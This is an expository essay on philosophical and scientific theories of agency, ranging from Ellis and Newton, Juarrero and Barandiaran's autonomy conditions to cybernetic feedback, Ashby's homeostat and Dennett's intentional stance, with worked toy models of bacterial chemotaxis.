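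Ellis's main evidence in his 2014 article is that when someone sees something new, the parietal lobe becomes active about a third of a second after the occipital lobe, although the two are almost next to each other. He puts the speed of a nerve impulse at about 100 miles an hour, which would carry it across five millimetres in roughly a tenth of a millisecond. The delay is therefore about 3,000 times longer than a direct relay would need. Ellis infers that the parietal lobe is not responding to the occipital lobe at all, and that the stimulus does not cause the response.

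That inference is too quick. The delay rules out a single impulse crossing the gap, but not a longer chain of events that the stimulus started. A letter that takes a week to reach the house next door has probably gone through a distant sorting office, but the neighbour still sent it. On Ellis's own account, the incoming stimulus arouses the thalamus, so it helps start the process.

He is also inconsistent about the timing. In one passage he says the frontal lobe has activated the parietal lobe before the occipital lobe processes the stimulus, but elsewhere he says the parietal lobe doesn't become active until a third of a second afterwards. Some of his sentences support a weaker claim, that the search begins before activity in the occipital lobe affects what the person consciously sees. That claim would fit the delay, but the stimulus could still have set off the search.

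In the interview Ellis relies more on the neuroscientist Carl Aurell, who reported that emotional areas of the brain become active earlier than the visual cortex. Aurell used electrodes on the surface of the head, which can time activity to the millisecond. Ellis prefers electrodes to the more popular kind of brain scan, which is too slow for this purpose, but he admits that it is hard to know exactly which area an electrode is picking up. He thinks the timing matters more than the location, but this claim depends on both, because the question is whether the emotional areas became active first.

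Ellis has more confidence in studies of people with lasting brain damage. The neurologist Antonio Damasio found that people who lose parts of the cortex lose particular skills but can remain conscious, whereas people who lose the deeper areas that initiate emotion and motivation lose consciousness. This is good evidence that consciousness depends on those deeper areas, but it does little to establish whether they become active before or after a stimulus arrives.

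### Attention, expectation and spontaneous activity

The evidence about expectation is more secure. People perceive an object more readily when experimenters have led them to expect it. When their attention is elsewhere, they can miss something in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. The neuroscientist Walter Freeman found that when cats are merely expecting the smell of fish, their brains produce the activity that goes with that smell. In all these cases, the animal's state before the stimulus affects what the stimulus does.

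Ellis concludes that needs direct attention, as they direct any other action. Because he treats directing attention as an action, he cannot use attention to explain what makes something an action without arguing in a circle. He has to begin with the needs themselves, which may be unconscious. The experiments on expectation do not show that needs come first either. A person may expect an object because an experimenter has just mentioned it, and a cat may expect fish because fish has arrived at that hour before. These cases count against the idea that the present stimulus accounts for behaviour, but Skinner could add the instruction and the earlier meals to the record.

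Ellis therefore needs motives that do not come from earlier stimuli or rewards, and he finds them in the work of the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp. Certain nerve cells that release dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline contain pacemakers, which keep them active without incoming signals. According to Panksepp, the brain's basic waking mechanisms can stay aroused without sensory input. Panksepp also thinks that mammals have an inborn system for seeking and exploring, which responds to imbalances in the body without previous learning.

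Older experiments support the same conclusion. In 2008 Ellis argued that exploration and play are rewarding in themselves, not just because they once led to food. He cited evidence that rats will cross an electrified grid to explore new territory, monkeys will solve complicated problems for a chance to look out of a window, and chickens would rather peck than eat.

A behaviourist can accept most of this by treating exploration as another thing that reinforces behaviour, as Skinner's remarks about a baby and a bell already suggested. Pacemaker nerve cells, which are active without a stimulus, are harder for a behaviourist to accept because they could help explain the unrewarded first movements that Skinner took for granted.

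Spontaneous activity is not enough for action, as the tremor of Parkinson's disease and the system that alternates between 0 and 1 show. Ellis's account is stronger when he combines spontaneity with need. On this view, an action starts from activity that requires no stimulus, and the organism's needs then guide that activity towards whatever in the surroundings will serve them. The alternating system meets only the first condition, and the weather station's controller has at most an engineered version of the second.

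Inhibiting movement is also part of the account. Ellis and Newton think that people understand objects partly by imagining what they could do with them. Imagining a movement involves nearly the same brain processes as making it, except that the brain stops the command before it reaches the muscles. Patients with utilisation behaviour cannot stop the command, so if they see a coffee cup they pick it up and drink from it, and if they see a bed they lie down in it. Dempsey reports that for Ellis a free choice involves letting an action go ahead uninhibited.

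These patients are a difficult case for anyone who identifies action with self-organisation. Their bodies repair and maintain themselves much as other people's do, yet the sight of the cup seems to set off the drinking. The R, P and BC argument cannot explain what has gone wrong, because the pattern of the whole organism continues. Ellis's account of inhibition can, because on that account action depends on the organism's ability to imagine a movement without having to make it. This is a more demanding condition than self-maintenance.

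### Where Ellis and Newton draw the line

Ellis and Newton know that their description of self-organisation applies to things that do not act, and they try to exclude some of these. A mineral crystal takes up the material it needs from its surroundings, but they point out that it is not alive. People sometimes say that atoms "want" to fill or empty their outer electron shells. Ellis and Newton accept this only as a description of what atoms tend to do, though they hope to show how felt emotion develops out of such tendencies. If one part of a thermostat fails, the device stops working instead of compensating for the loss.

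The test for thermostats has to be a matter of degree. A person cannot grow a new heart, and a body on life support survives only because machines perform some of its functions. Ellis and Newton classify life support as external control and contrast it with the self-organisation of a healthy body. But a patient on a ventilator may still decide to squeeze a visitor's hand. If so, whether someone acts cannot depend simply on how many vital functions they maintain without help.

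The most important case they exclude is a robot designed to replace its own parts when they fail. They say it only reacts, because it results from causal operations on it and because something outside it regulates it. The first reason does not distinguish the robot from an organism, since Ellis grants that mechanical causes in the embryo produced the organism's tendency to reorganise itself. The second is more promising but needs a separate argument, since a robot that replaces its own failed parts seems to control exactly the conditions that the R, P and BC argument describes.

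Their account of motivation gives a better reason to deny that the robot acts. *The Emergence of Consciousness*, a 2010 review article, summarises them as holding that self-organising processes serve the organism's overall wellbeing. In the interview, Ellis says that computers cannot give any action value or meaning because they are not alive. *The central role of emotion-driven self-organization in consciousness* (Ellis, 2025) again treats emotion as driving the activity that a brain starts for itself, and connects this with the brain's capacity to rewire itself. On this reading, the robot fails to act because nothing matters to it, however well it replaces its parts. That may be true, but the six steps about background conditions do not establish this claim about needs and feelings.

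## Action as the work of a self-maintaining whole

Juarrero and theorists of autonomy say more than Ellis and Newton do about what makes behaviour the work of a whole system. Juarrero holds that behaviour is action when a meaningful intention constrains it from beginning to end. Theorists of autonomy start with single cells and hold that a system acts when it regulates its interactions with its surroundings in ways that help it keep existing.

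### Two kinds of constraint

Juarrero traces the problem of action to Aristotle, who held that nothing can move itself. On that view, something other than the wink must make a winking eyelid move. Many later philosophers assumed that an intention sets the body moving the way a cue moves a billiard ball. In a review of Juarrero's 1999 book, the philosopher John Collier describes the dilemma this creates. If the intention belongs to a separate soul, nobody can explain how it moves the body. If it is a physical event, it was caused by earlier physical events that can be traced back to causes outside the person.

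Juarrero replies that a whole can affect its parts by constraining them, without pushing them. She takes her account of constraints from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. If every letter were equally likely at every point in a text, the text would be noise. Two kinds of constraint prevent this. A context-free constraint makes some items more likely than others whatever surrounds them, just as some letters are more common in English than others. A context-sensitive constraint makes the likelihood of one item depend on another. For example, once "-tio" has appeared near the end of an English noun, the next letter is very unlikely to be "a".

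With n possible items, the two kinds of constraint can be written as

context-free: P(x) ≠ 1/n

context-sensitive: P(x | y) ≠ P(x)

where P(x) is the probability of item x and P(x | y) is its probability given that y has occurred.

An example with coins shows why the difference matters. Suppose someone weights two coins so that each lands heads nine times in ten. This is a context-free constraint, and the coins remain separate, because knowing how one landed doesn't help predict the other. Now suppose someone joins two fair coins with a short rod so that they always land the same way up. The rod has turned the two coins into one object, though each still lands heads half the time.

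The rod also reduces the possible results from four to two, and Juarrero accepts that parts lose some freedom when they join a whole. Worker bees, for example, lose the ability to reproduce. But she argues that constraints also create possibilities, because otherwise organisms would be able to do less and less as they developed, and the opposite happens. A hive can do things that no single bee can, and a laser beam can seal a wound although its individual light waves cannot. These new abilities belong to the whole, so they are compatible with the parts' loss of freedom.

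In chemistry, a catalyst imposes a context-sensitive constraint by making a particular reaction more likely. Suppose molecule A speeds up the production of B, B speeds up the production of C, and C speeds up the production of A. In this closed loop, the amount of each molecule depends on the amounts of the others. The loop also takes up molecules that fit it and excludes others, and Juarrero concludes that a self-organising system's own organisation determines which stimuli it will respond to. Dewey made much the same point about a reader and a hunter who hear the same noise. The philosopher Mario Bunge objected that a whole cannot act on its parts, which would threaten every theory of this type.

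Juarrero, in *Context Changes Everything* (2023), keeps the distinction but calls the two kinds context-independent and context-dependent. The book also divides constraints by what they do. According to EAPAD's short description of the book, enabling constraints bring a coherent whole into being, and constitutive constraints maintain it and then become governing constraints, which regulate how it behaves. In the chemical loop, the links between particular molecules are enabling constraints. The finished loop is a constitutive constraint because it keeps itself going, and a governing one because it affects which reactions happen next.

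### Intentions that last as long as the action

Juarrero pictures a person's tendencies as a landscape, with valleys for things the person is likely to do and ridges for things the person tends to avoid. Experience reshapes the landscape, and so does forming an intention. When someone decides to greet a friend, waving and saying hello become more likely, and turning away less likely. The intention alters the odds of one movement after another until the greeting is over, without having to push the arm.

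She therefore counts behaviour as action if it flows from an intention because of what that intention means, and if the intention constrains the behaviour until the behaviour ends. An intention that only sets off the behaviour is not enough.

Donald Davidson's example of a climber shows why philosophers want the stronger condition. The climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens, and the other man falls. His wish caused what he wished for, yet he did not drop the man. On Juarrero's criterion, the loosening of his grip was not an action, because the wish made him nervous but did not guide his fingers.

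She describes such failures as equivocation or noise. Equivocation is information that leaves a source but does not arrive, and noise is anything that arrives without having come from the source. The movement of the climber's fingers was noise in this sense, as is a muscle spasm that lifts someone's arm just as they were about to raise it. The same nerve cells may take part in the spasm and in a deliberate movement. Juarrero distinguishes the two by whether the activity in those cells carries the intention, much as Ellis treats the pattern as more important than the substratum that carries it.

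The criterion also covers omissions, but only if the person is aware of them. If Byron remembers his promise to water his neighbour's plant and decides not to, then not watering it is something he does. If he forgets, it is not, though his neighbour may still blame him.

Collier thinks Juarrero's approach is promising and handles several standard puzzles about action well, but he finds some details unlikely or vague and would have liked more explicit definitions of action and decision. The theory also depends on some brain activity having meaning, because Juarrero holds that a movement is a wave rather than a spasm only if a meaningful intention constrains it. She speculates that consciousness emerges when the brain organises itself in the right way, but this does not explain why a pattern of brain activity is about, for example, a friend. Her theory therefore explains how a meaningful intention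 could guide the body, but largely takes for granted that the intention has meaning.

Self-organisation alone is not enough for action. Juarrero describes all self-organising structures, "from hurricanes to ecosystems", as directed towards goals, since they tend to preserve the whole at the expense of their parts. But she doesn't think hurricanes have intentions. In her theory, meaning separates actions from the other things self-organising systems do.

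### Explaining actions by telling stories

By the middle of the twentieth century, many philosophers believed that explaining an event meant deducing it from a law of nature and the starting conditions. Astronomers explain eclipses this way. Juarrero accepts the method for isolated systems whose past and surroundings make little difference. She thinks it fails for people, because what a person does depends on a long history, and small differences in that history can have large effects. For example, a difference of one part in a million that doubles every day is larger than the original quantity after twenty days, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

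She proposes explaining actions by narrative instead. The narrator describes the options the person saw and how strongly each attracted them, then recounts what the person did and explains each choice. The narrator must also separate what the intention contributed from what came from circumstances or chance. Because nobody can observe the intention directly, the narrator infers it from the person's character and then checks whether the person's other acts fit that character. The acts are evidence of the character that explains them, just as the sentences of a book help a reader understand the whole book, which in turn helps them understand each sentence.

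Sudden changes need a different story. At the end of Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Nora leaves her husband and children. Nobody could have predicted this from her earlier habits, but by the end the audience understands why she goes. Juarrero's other example is an alcoholic who gives up drinking. The person's former state of mind cannot explain the change, because it is what changed. The story has to recount how the person reached breaking point and which event, perhaps a trivial one, set off the change.

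This is a good description of how people understand one another, but it does not establish that actions are a special kind of event. Juarrero says that a snowflake's structure also records its history, and that explaining a snowflake requires the relevant background. Unpredictability does not establish it either. A deterministic rule may fix each of Nora's states from the last one and what reaches her, even if nobody could measure her first state accurately enough to predict the later ones. Nora's story differs from the snowflake's because it includes what she wanted and believed, so the difference again depends on meaning.

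A narrative may also be too easy to construct. Once Nora has left, her unhappiness seems to explain why, but if she had stayed, her love for her children would have seemed to explain that just as well. Juarrero admits that interpretations are always fallible and that an explainer may mistake noise for the effect of an intention. Checking a story against the person's other behaviour reduces this risk, but it helps least with abrupt changes, where Juarrero thinks stories are most necessary.

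### Three conditions for being an agent

Theorists of autonomy want an account of acting that applies to creatures without intentions. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) complain that most definitions of an agent already assume what they should explain. For example, Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook defines an agent partly by its acting on its environment. *Defining Agency* starts from the idea of a system that does something by itself, according to a goal or norm, in some environment. It derives three conditions from this idea and holds that a system is an agent if and only if it meets all three.

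The first condition is individuality, which means that the system itself separates what belongs to it from what does not. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every individual needed an observer to mark it off, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues follow the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued that organisms have an identity of their own, whereas artefacts get theirs from people.

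They call the condition that the system is the source of the activity interactional asymmetry. One way to define a source is by energy, so that an agent is whatever powers the movement. But a gliding bird travels mainly on the energy of the wind and still seems to act, by adjusting its wings. Statistics do not settle the matter either. Apart from a split second at the start, someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in much the same way. Barandiaran and his co-authors conclude that an agent need not dominate the interaction at every moment. It has to be able to change the conditions under which the interaction takes place:

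dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the system and E is the state of its environment. The first two equations give the rate at which each changes, and each rate depends on both states. Q is the set of all conditions and constraints on their interaction. In the last equation, the system's own state changes p, one or more of these conditions, over some period T. The diver's muscles, for instance, change the conditions from standing on solid ground to free fall. Gravity then does nearly all the work, but under conditions the diver brought about.

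This is close to Ellis and Newton's view that a system acts by controlling its background conditions, and Q likewise includes conditions that the system cannot change. It also has a similar weakness, in that the equations seem to fit a river as well as a diver, because a river reshapes its bed, which then channels the river differently. Barandiaran and his co-authors admit that this part of their account is incomplete, and do not think asymmetry is enough without the other conditions.

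Normativity requires the system to regulate its activity according to a norm of its own. An agent can fail to do what it needs to do, unlike a planet, which cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. This is the condition Parkinsonian tremor fails to meet, because the shaking does not serve or respond to any norm that the person's organisation generates.

A table of the cases that Barandiaran and colleagues discuss shows how the conditions work together:

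| Case | Individual? | Source of the activity? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinsonian tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose metabolism affects its swimming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

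Something can benefit a system without being the system's action. Warmth keeps the kitten alive, but the mother provides it. If the kitten had mewed until she came, it would have helped bring about its own warmth, and the case would be much closer to action.

The classification applies to particular interactions, so an organism can be an agent in one and not in another. Someone telling a story is acting, even if their hand is trembling at the same time and the tremor is not an action. Likewise, a cell can act when it swims but not when water passes through its membrane by osmosis. The account also gives a reason to doubt that the patients who drink whenever they see a cup are acting. Barandiaran and his colleagues say that an agent acts as a whole, and that the isolated working of one internal mechanism does not count. If the sight of the cup sets off a routine that the rest of the person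 cannot stop, the drinking may be more like the tremor than it appears.

### The tornado

A tornado is harder to exclude than a gas. Barandiaran allows that it has a rudimentary identity, because its motion helps maintain its form, and that it changes its surroundings in ways that still air cannot. So it partly meets the conditions of individuality and asymmetry. But a tornado disappears when the temperature or pressure changes, and it can do nothing to prevent this.

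A tornado lasts only while it has warm, moist air, and a bacterium only while it has sugar. Someone might therefore object that the air is good for the tornado just as sugar is good for the bacterium, and that the tornado has a norm too. Barandiaran replies that the two are organised differently. In the simplest self-organising systems, such as convection cells, all the molecules contribute to one overall pattern in much the same way. In a living cell, different parts do different jobs, and each can do its job well or badly. A tornado also has no way to find more warm air when it loses its supply.

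Barandiaran acknowledges that the line is not sharp. He treats supercell thunderstorms as intermediate cases because they have distinct parts that help sustain the storm and they develop over time, but they are short-lived and have little ability to adapt. Such cases fit more easily with a theory on which agency comes in degrees than with Barandiaran's strict "if and only if".

### Parts that produce one another

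In 2015 Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio proposed a more exact account of how an organism's parts depend on one another, which they called closure of constraints. They define a constraint as something that affects a process but remains unchanged while the process takes place. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction without being used up. Over longer periods enzymes break down, and something has to replace them. A set of constraints has closure if each one depends on at least one other in the set for its production or upkeep, and at least one other depends on it in turn.

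A highly simplified cell illustrates the definition. Let an arrow mean "helps to produce or maintain":

membrane → ribosomes → enzyme → membrane

The membrane keeps the ingredients for new ribosomes from drifting away. The ribosomes, which build proteins, make the enzyme. The enzyme speeds up the reaction that produces new material for the membrane. Removing any one of the three eventually destroys the others. If the enzyme disappears, the membrane decays, the ingredients leak out, and the cell can no longer make ribosomes.

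In the heated liquid the arrows run differently:

dish → convection rolls ← heater

The rolls depend on the dish and the heater, but neither depends on the rolls, so this set of constraints lacks closure.

Closure does not mean that a cell is cut off from the world, since it still needs food and has to get rid of waste. Barandiaran shows this with a diagram of a protocell, a simple precursor of living cells, in which three reactions form a loop:

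A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food, W is waste and M is a molecule that goes into the membrane. Adding the reactions together gives

A + F → 2A + M + W

Each complete turn therefore uses one unit of food, turns one A into two and adds a molecule to the membrane. The food comes from outside, but the loop produces A, B, C and M itself.

Barandiaran finds norms in this arrangement. The membrane has to let food in slowly enough that the cell doesn't burst, but quickly enough to keep the loop running. B has to produce M fast enough to replace the membrane molecules that decay. If B produces too little, it fails at something the rest of the cell needs, whether or not anyone observes it. A sceptic can accept all the chemistry and still deny that "the cell needs M" means anything more than "the cell will fall apart without M". Whether survival can supply a real norm is a major dispute about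 the theory.

Dependence also determines where the agent stops. Barandiaran and colleagues count a process as part of the system if it depends on another process in the network and enables another. Sugar production outside a cell may help the cell without depending on it, so this process counts as part of the environment. However, if a farmer lives entirely off a dairy herd that would die without the farmer's care, the rule seems to make the farmer and the cows a single system. Barandiaran and colleagues allow autonomous systems to exist at several scales and to overlap, so they could accept that the farm is one such system and the farmer another. But then the rule alone does not identify the individual who acts.

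The account differs from evolutionary explanations of purpose. Shirt-Ediss (2016), in *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells*, contrasts the view that life consists in reproduction and evolution across generations with the view that it consists in how a cell maintains itself now. When a sceptic describes a bacterium as a thermostat built by natural selection, a theorist of autonomy can accept the evolutionary history and still say that the bacterium's norms depend on what it now needs to stay alive. On that view, a cell assembled from scratch in a laboratory would have the same norms as one with billions of years of ancestors.

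### Responding before it is too late

A self-maintaining system either keeps going or stops, so self-maintenance alone gives it only a very crude standard of success. Di Paolo argued in 2005 that an organism also needs what he called adaptivity before its situation can be better or worse for it while it is still alive. An adaptive system detects that its state is moving towards the limits of what it can survive, and acts to reverse the trend before it reaches them.

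Let v be how far a system is from the point at which it can no longer survive. A tough system, such as a dry seed, may survive a bad winter because its v was large to begin with. An adaptive system responds when v is falling. For example, someone on a hot day moves into the shade long before heatstroke because they already feel uncomfortable.

Barandiaran and colleagues quote Di Paolo's description of an action as an event with four phases. The organism senses a harmful tendency, activates a response, reverses the tendency and then switches the response off. This gives an action a beginning and end that depend on the organism's needs. It also fits Juarrero's requirement that whatever makes behaviour an action must keep affecting it after it starts, though here a need guides the behaviour, rather than an intention.

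Barandiaran and his co-authors combine these ideas by defining an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment. "Coupling" means the two-way interaction that the equations for S and E describe, and the regulation has to help maintain some of the processes that make up the system. They think organisms that regulate their surroundings in this way are agents, but they don't think a system has to be alive to be one. Self-sustaining patterns of brain activity, habits and social practices might also be autonomous in their sense. The definition could therefore include machines, and later writers have applied its conditions to language models.

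### A cell that steers by its metabolism

Bacterial swimming is the standard example of minimal agency. A bacterium alternates between swimming forwards and changing direction, and in a favourable environment the pattern of these changes tends to carry it towards food. Such movement in response to chemicals is called chemotaxis. As Barandiaran and colleagues point out, the bacterium registers only a quantity that rises and falls as it moves, so it has no map of the sugar around it.

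The important point for the theory is which quantity controls a cell's swimming. In a fixed-response cell, surface receptors detect a chemical and adjust the motor in the same way whether or not the cell can use that chemical. In metabolism-based chemotaxis, the motor depends on how well the cell's chemistry is running. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo published a simulation of the second arrangement in 2010. An invented model much simpler than a real bacterium is enough to show the difference.

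Suppose two cells each live in a narrow channel with five places, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Each starts at place 3 with 6 units of stored energy, facing left, and dies if its energy reaches zero. At every step a cell moves one place forwards, or stays put if it is at the end. It then absorbs the food there and spends 3 units on staying alive:

new energy = old energy + food at this place − 3

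Each cell turns round only if its signal has fallen since the last step. The fixed-response cell's signal is the amount of a chemical that its receptors detect, while the metabolism-based cell's signal is the amount of energy its metabolism has just produced.

In the first channel, the chemical is food, and the amount at each place equals the place's number. Both cells move left to place 2, where their signals fall from 3 to 2. They turn round, swim to place 5 and stay there. Each has 12 units of energy after six steps, and an observer could not tell them apart. Their behaviour also has Di Paolo's phases, since each cell detects a decline, turns, improves its situation and then stops turning. Neither drops below 5 units.

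In the second channel, the receptors detect a useless lookalike, whose amount again equals the place's number. The real food runs the other way, with 5 units at place 1 and 1 unit at place 5, and the receptors do not detect it. Both cells can digest it. The results are now very different:

| Step | Fixed-response cell: place | Energy | Metabolism-based cell: place | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
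| Start | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 17 |

The fixed-response cell swims away from food and starves while surrounded by a substance it cannot eat. The metabolism-based cell finds food for which it has no receptor, because it responds to the food's effect on its metabolism. Its behaviour also depends on its internal state, so if it lost the ability to digest this food, it would stop using the food to guide its movement.

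Barandiaran and colleagues argue in a footnote that a subsystem works like an external constraint if it regulates behaviour by a fixed norm regardless of the agent's state. On a strict reading, the fixed-response cell does not act even in the first channel, where it behaves exactly like the other cell. This fits their view that we cannot identify an agent from its behaviour alone and have to look at how it is organised.

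The rule would exclude too much if taken that strictly. A dog that smells meat responds to a chemical before the meat has done anything for its metabolism, and detecting food at a distance is a great advantage. But the smell affects a hungry dog more than one that has just eaten. Barandiaran and his colleagues describe the bacterium's sensory system as specialised but open to influence from its metabolism. A more plausible rule would require only this openness, so receptors could guide an action as long as the organism's condition can alter what they do.

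The model is also easy to imitate. A toy car could run on a solar panel, like the weather station's controller, and turn round whenever the panel produced less electricity. The car's electricity does not build its wheels or its panel, whereas a real cell's metabolism produces the parts it swims with. The invented cell builds nothing either, and its energy is only a number. So the example supports the claim that a system's own condition can guide its behaviour, but the claim that the system thereby follows a norm of its own depends on closure.

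### Looking ahead

Another limitation of the metabolism-based cell is that it reacts only to changes that have already happened. Suppose the five places hold 4, 3, 1, 6 and 8 units of food, and the cell starts at place 2 with 6 units of energy, facing right. It moves to place 3, finds less food and turns back. It ends up at place 1, where it gains 1 unit a step. It had enough energy to cross the poor stretch and reach place 5, where it would have gained 5 units a step.

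In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) distinguish autonomy, goal-directedness, agency and open-endedness, which other writers often conflate. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the constraints that make it up, and goal-directed if its behaviour tends to keep it viable. It has agency only if its own organisation anticipates what may happen and selects among possible ways of interacting with the environment accordingly. An open-ended system goes further, because it can change what counts as viable for it and which possibilities it has.

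On this proposal, the invented cell may be goal-directed but isn't yet an agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson think accounts such as the 2009 one are too permissive, because flames, hurricanes and thermostats can also show stable behaviour. This criticism is largely unfair to Barandiaran and his co-authors. They too reject norms that an observer assigns, and a thermostat does not regenerate the processes it depends on. The stronger objection is that their definition counts cells as agents when they respond well to the present but cannot take account of anything else.

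Which systems the new condition excludes depends on what counts as anticipation. López-Díaz and Gershenson point out that the constraints in an organism decay and regenerate at different speeds. A cell may have to start making an enzyme well before its supply runs out, so what it does now serves a later need. They hold that such a self-producing organisation already has a primitive form of anticipation once it unfolds over time. If that is enough for agency, most living cells would qualify, and the threshold would be close to the one they criticise. If agency requires a cell to compare possible futures, as a person does when deciding whether to cross a desert, many bacteria would probably not qualify.

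They offer a provisional list of signs by which researchers might detect anticipation. The hard part will be distinguishing it from a fixed response to an early warning. If a cell prepares for a shortage whenever the temperature drops, it may be anticipating the shortage, or it may only be reacting to the cold in a way that helped its ancestors survive. An experimenter could tell which by changing what the cold leads to and seeing whether the same cell changes its preparations.

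## Agency as goal-directed behaviour in any material

Ellis and Newton, Juarrero and Barandiaran think that whether a system acts depends on how it works inside. Many engineers, computer scientists and philosophers think instead that a system acts if it reliably reaches some end in varied circumstances, whether it is made of cells or circuits, and whether it evolved or was built.

### Purpose as feedback

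This view grew out of military research. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as narrowing the gap between the present state and an intended one. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) then used this idea to classify the behaviour of both animals and machines.

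"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) ignores an object's internal structure and considers only how its output relates to its input. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. People make clocks for a purpose, but a clock's own behaviour is not purposeful in this sense, because its hands are not moving towards any final condition. The behaviour of a torpedo that steers towards its target is purposeful, because reaching the target is a final condition.

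Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, but argued that purpose in voluntary action is a physiological fact. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses to bring it to their mouth, but does not choose which muscles to contract or in what order.

The torpedo steers by negative feedback, which means that its present distance from the goal controls its next movement. A simple equation shows how this works. Let e be the error, and suppose that an object corrects a fraction k of it at each step:

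e(t+1) = (1 − k) e(t)

If each correction is half the error, an error of 8 shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. If each correction is 2.5 times the error, the object overshoots by more each time, and the error goes from 8 to −12, then 18, then −27. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same growing overshoot in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. When such a patient carries a glass of water to their mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

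Some purposeful behaviour also involves prediction. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. López-Díaz and Gershenson make anticipation a condition of agency, but for Rosenblueth and colleagues it only makes purposeful behaviour more sophisticated. Rosenblueth and colleagues' requirement about energy is harder to defend, because it classes a soaring bird as passive. A similar case led Barandiaran and colleagues to reject energy as the test of action.

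Feedback explains how a goal can guide behaviour without a future event causing a present one. The torpedo responds to an error that exists now, and it would do so even if it were going to miss. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore saw no conflict between purpose and determinism. The philosopher Helen Steward, however, as described in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), thinks that most animals, if not all, are agents, and that even the simplest of them could not exist in a fully determined world. If she is right, feedback is not enough for action, because feedback would work in such a world.

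### A machine that changes its own connections

A torpedo's steering works only if somebody has connected it correctly. If the rudder turns the wrong way, every correction makes the error larger. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) describes the homeostat, a machine he built that can recover from this kind of fault.

The homeostat has four units, each with a magnet on top that swings on a pivot. A wire on the magnet dips into a trough of water and picks up a voltage that depends on the magnet's position. The further the magnet swings from the centre, the larger the current its unit sends to the other three units, where coils turn the current into a push on their magnets. Each connection has one setting for the strength of the push and another for its direction. With some combinations of settings, the magnets resist nudges and return to the centre, while with others they drive one another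 further and further from it.

Each unit also has a rotary switch with 25 positions, each giving different settings that Ashby took from a table of random numbers. When a magnet swings more than about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay moves the switch to its next position, and the switch keeps moving at intervals until the magnet comes back. Four switches give 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. The switches stop at the first stable combination they reach, and no part of the machine calculates which combinations will be stable.

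Ashby tested a single unit by making it act on itself and then reversing the connection. The magnet moved away from the centre, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to bring the magnet back. When he reversed the connection again, three new settings failed before a fourth worked. In another test, he joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together, which he had not thought of when he built the machine. The homeostat became unstable and then settled into a combination that worked with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again.

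An automatic pilot shows the practical difference. If an engineer connects an ordinary one the wrong way round, it responds to a slight roll by rolling the aeroplane further, and never corrects the error. Ashby pointed out that a homeostat would make the same mistake only until the roll was large enough to change its settings.

He thought that animals learn in much the same way. An organism has what he called essential variables, which must stay within certain limits for it to survive. Its behaviour has to change before any of these variables reaches its limit, just as the homeostat's switches move when a magnet passes 45 degrees. His example was *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that the biologist Herbert Jennings had studied. When irritating grains drift onto it, *Stentor* bends aside, then reverses the current of water that brings the grains, then contracts into its tube. If the grains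 keep coming, it eventually breaks loose and swims away.

Ashby's idea of trial and error fits this case only partly. He assumed that each trial has no special relation to the one before, and his homeostat has only a list of random settings. But Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, cites 2019 work by Dexter and colleagues showing that *Stentor* switches between its responses in a non-random order. It seems to have a repertoire in which some responses tend to come before others.

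The homeostat is a problem for Ellis and Newton. The settings of its connections are background conditions, because its magnets return to the centre after a nudge only if the settings suit the circumstances. The machine changes these settings itself when they fail, even for faults that nobody listed in advance, such as the glass fibre. So it does what their argument requires of R, the pattern that rearranges its own background conditions, although it is a collection of magnets, valves and wires. As with the self-repairing robot, Ellis would have to rely instead on the claim that nothing matters to the machine. Ashby chose the 45-degree limit, and a magnet that passes it does the machine no harm.

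### The intentional stance

Feedback does not settle which systems have goals, because people can describe almost anything as pursuing one, even a falling stone as trying to reach the ground. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed judging such descriptions by how useful they are. Taking the physical stance means predicting what a thing will do from its materials and the laws of physics. Taking the design stance means predicting from how the thing is supposed to work, as people do with alarm clocks. Taking the intentional stance means treating the thing as a rational agent and predicting that it will do whatever its beliefs and desires make reasonable.

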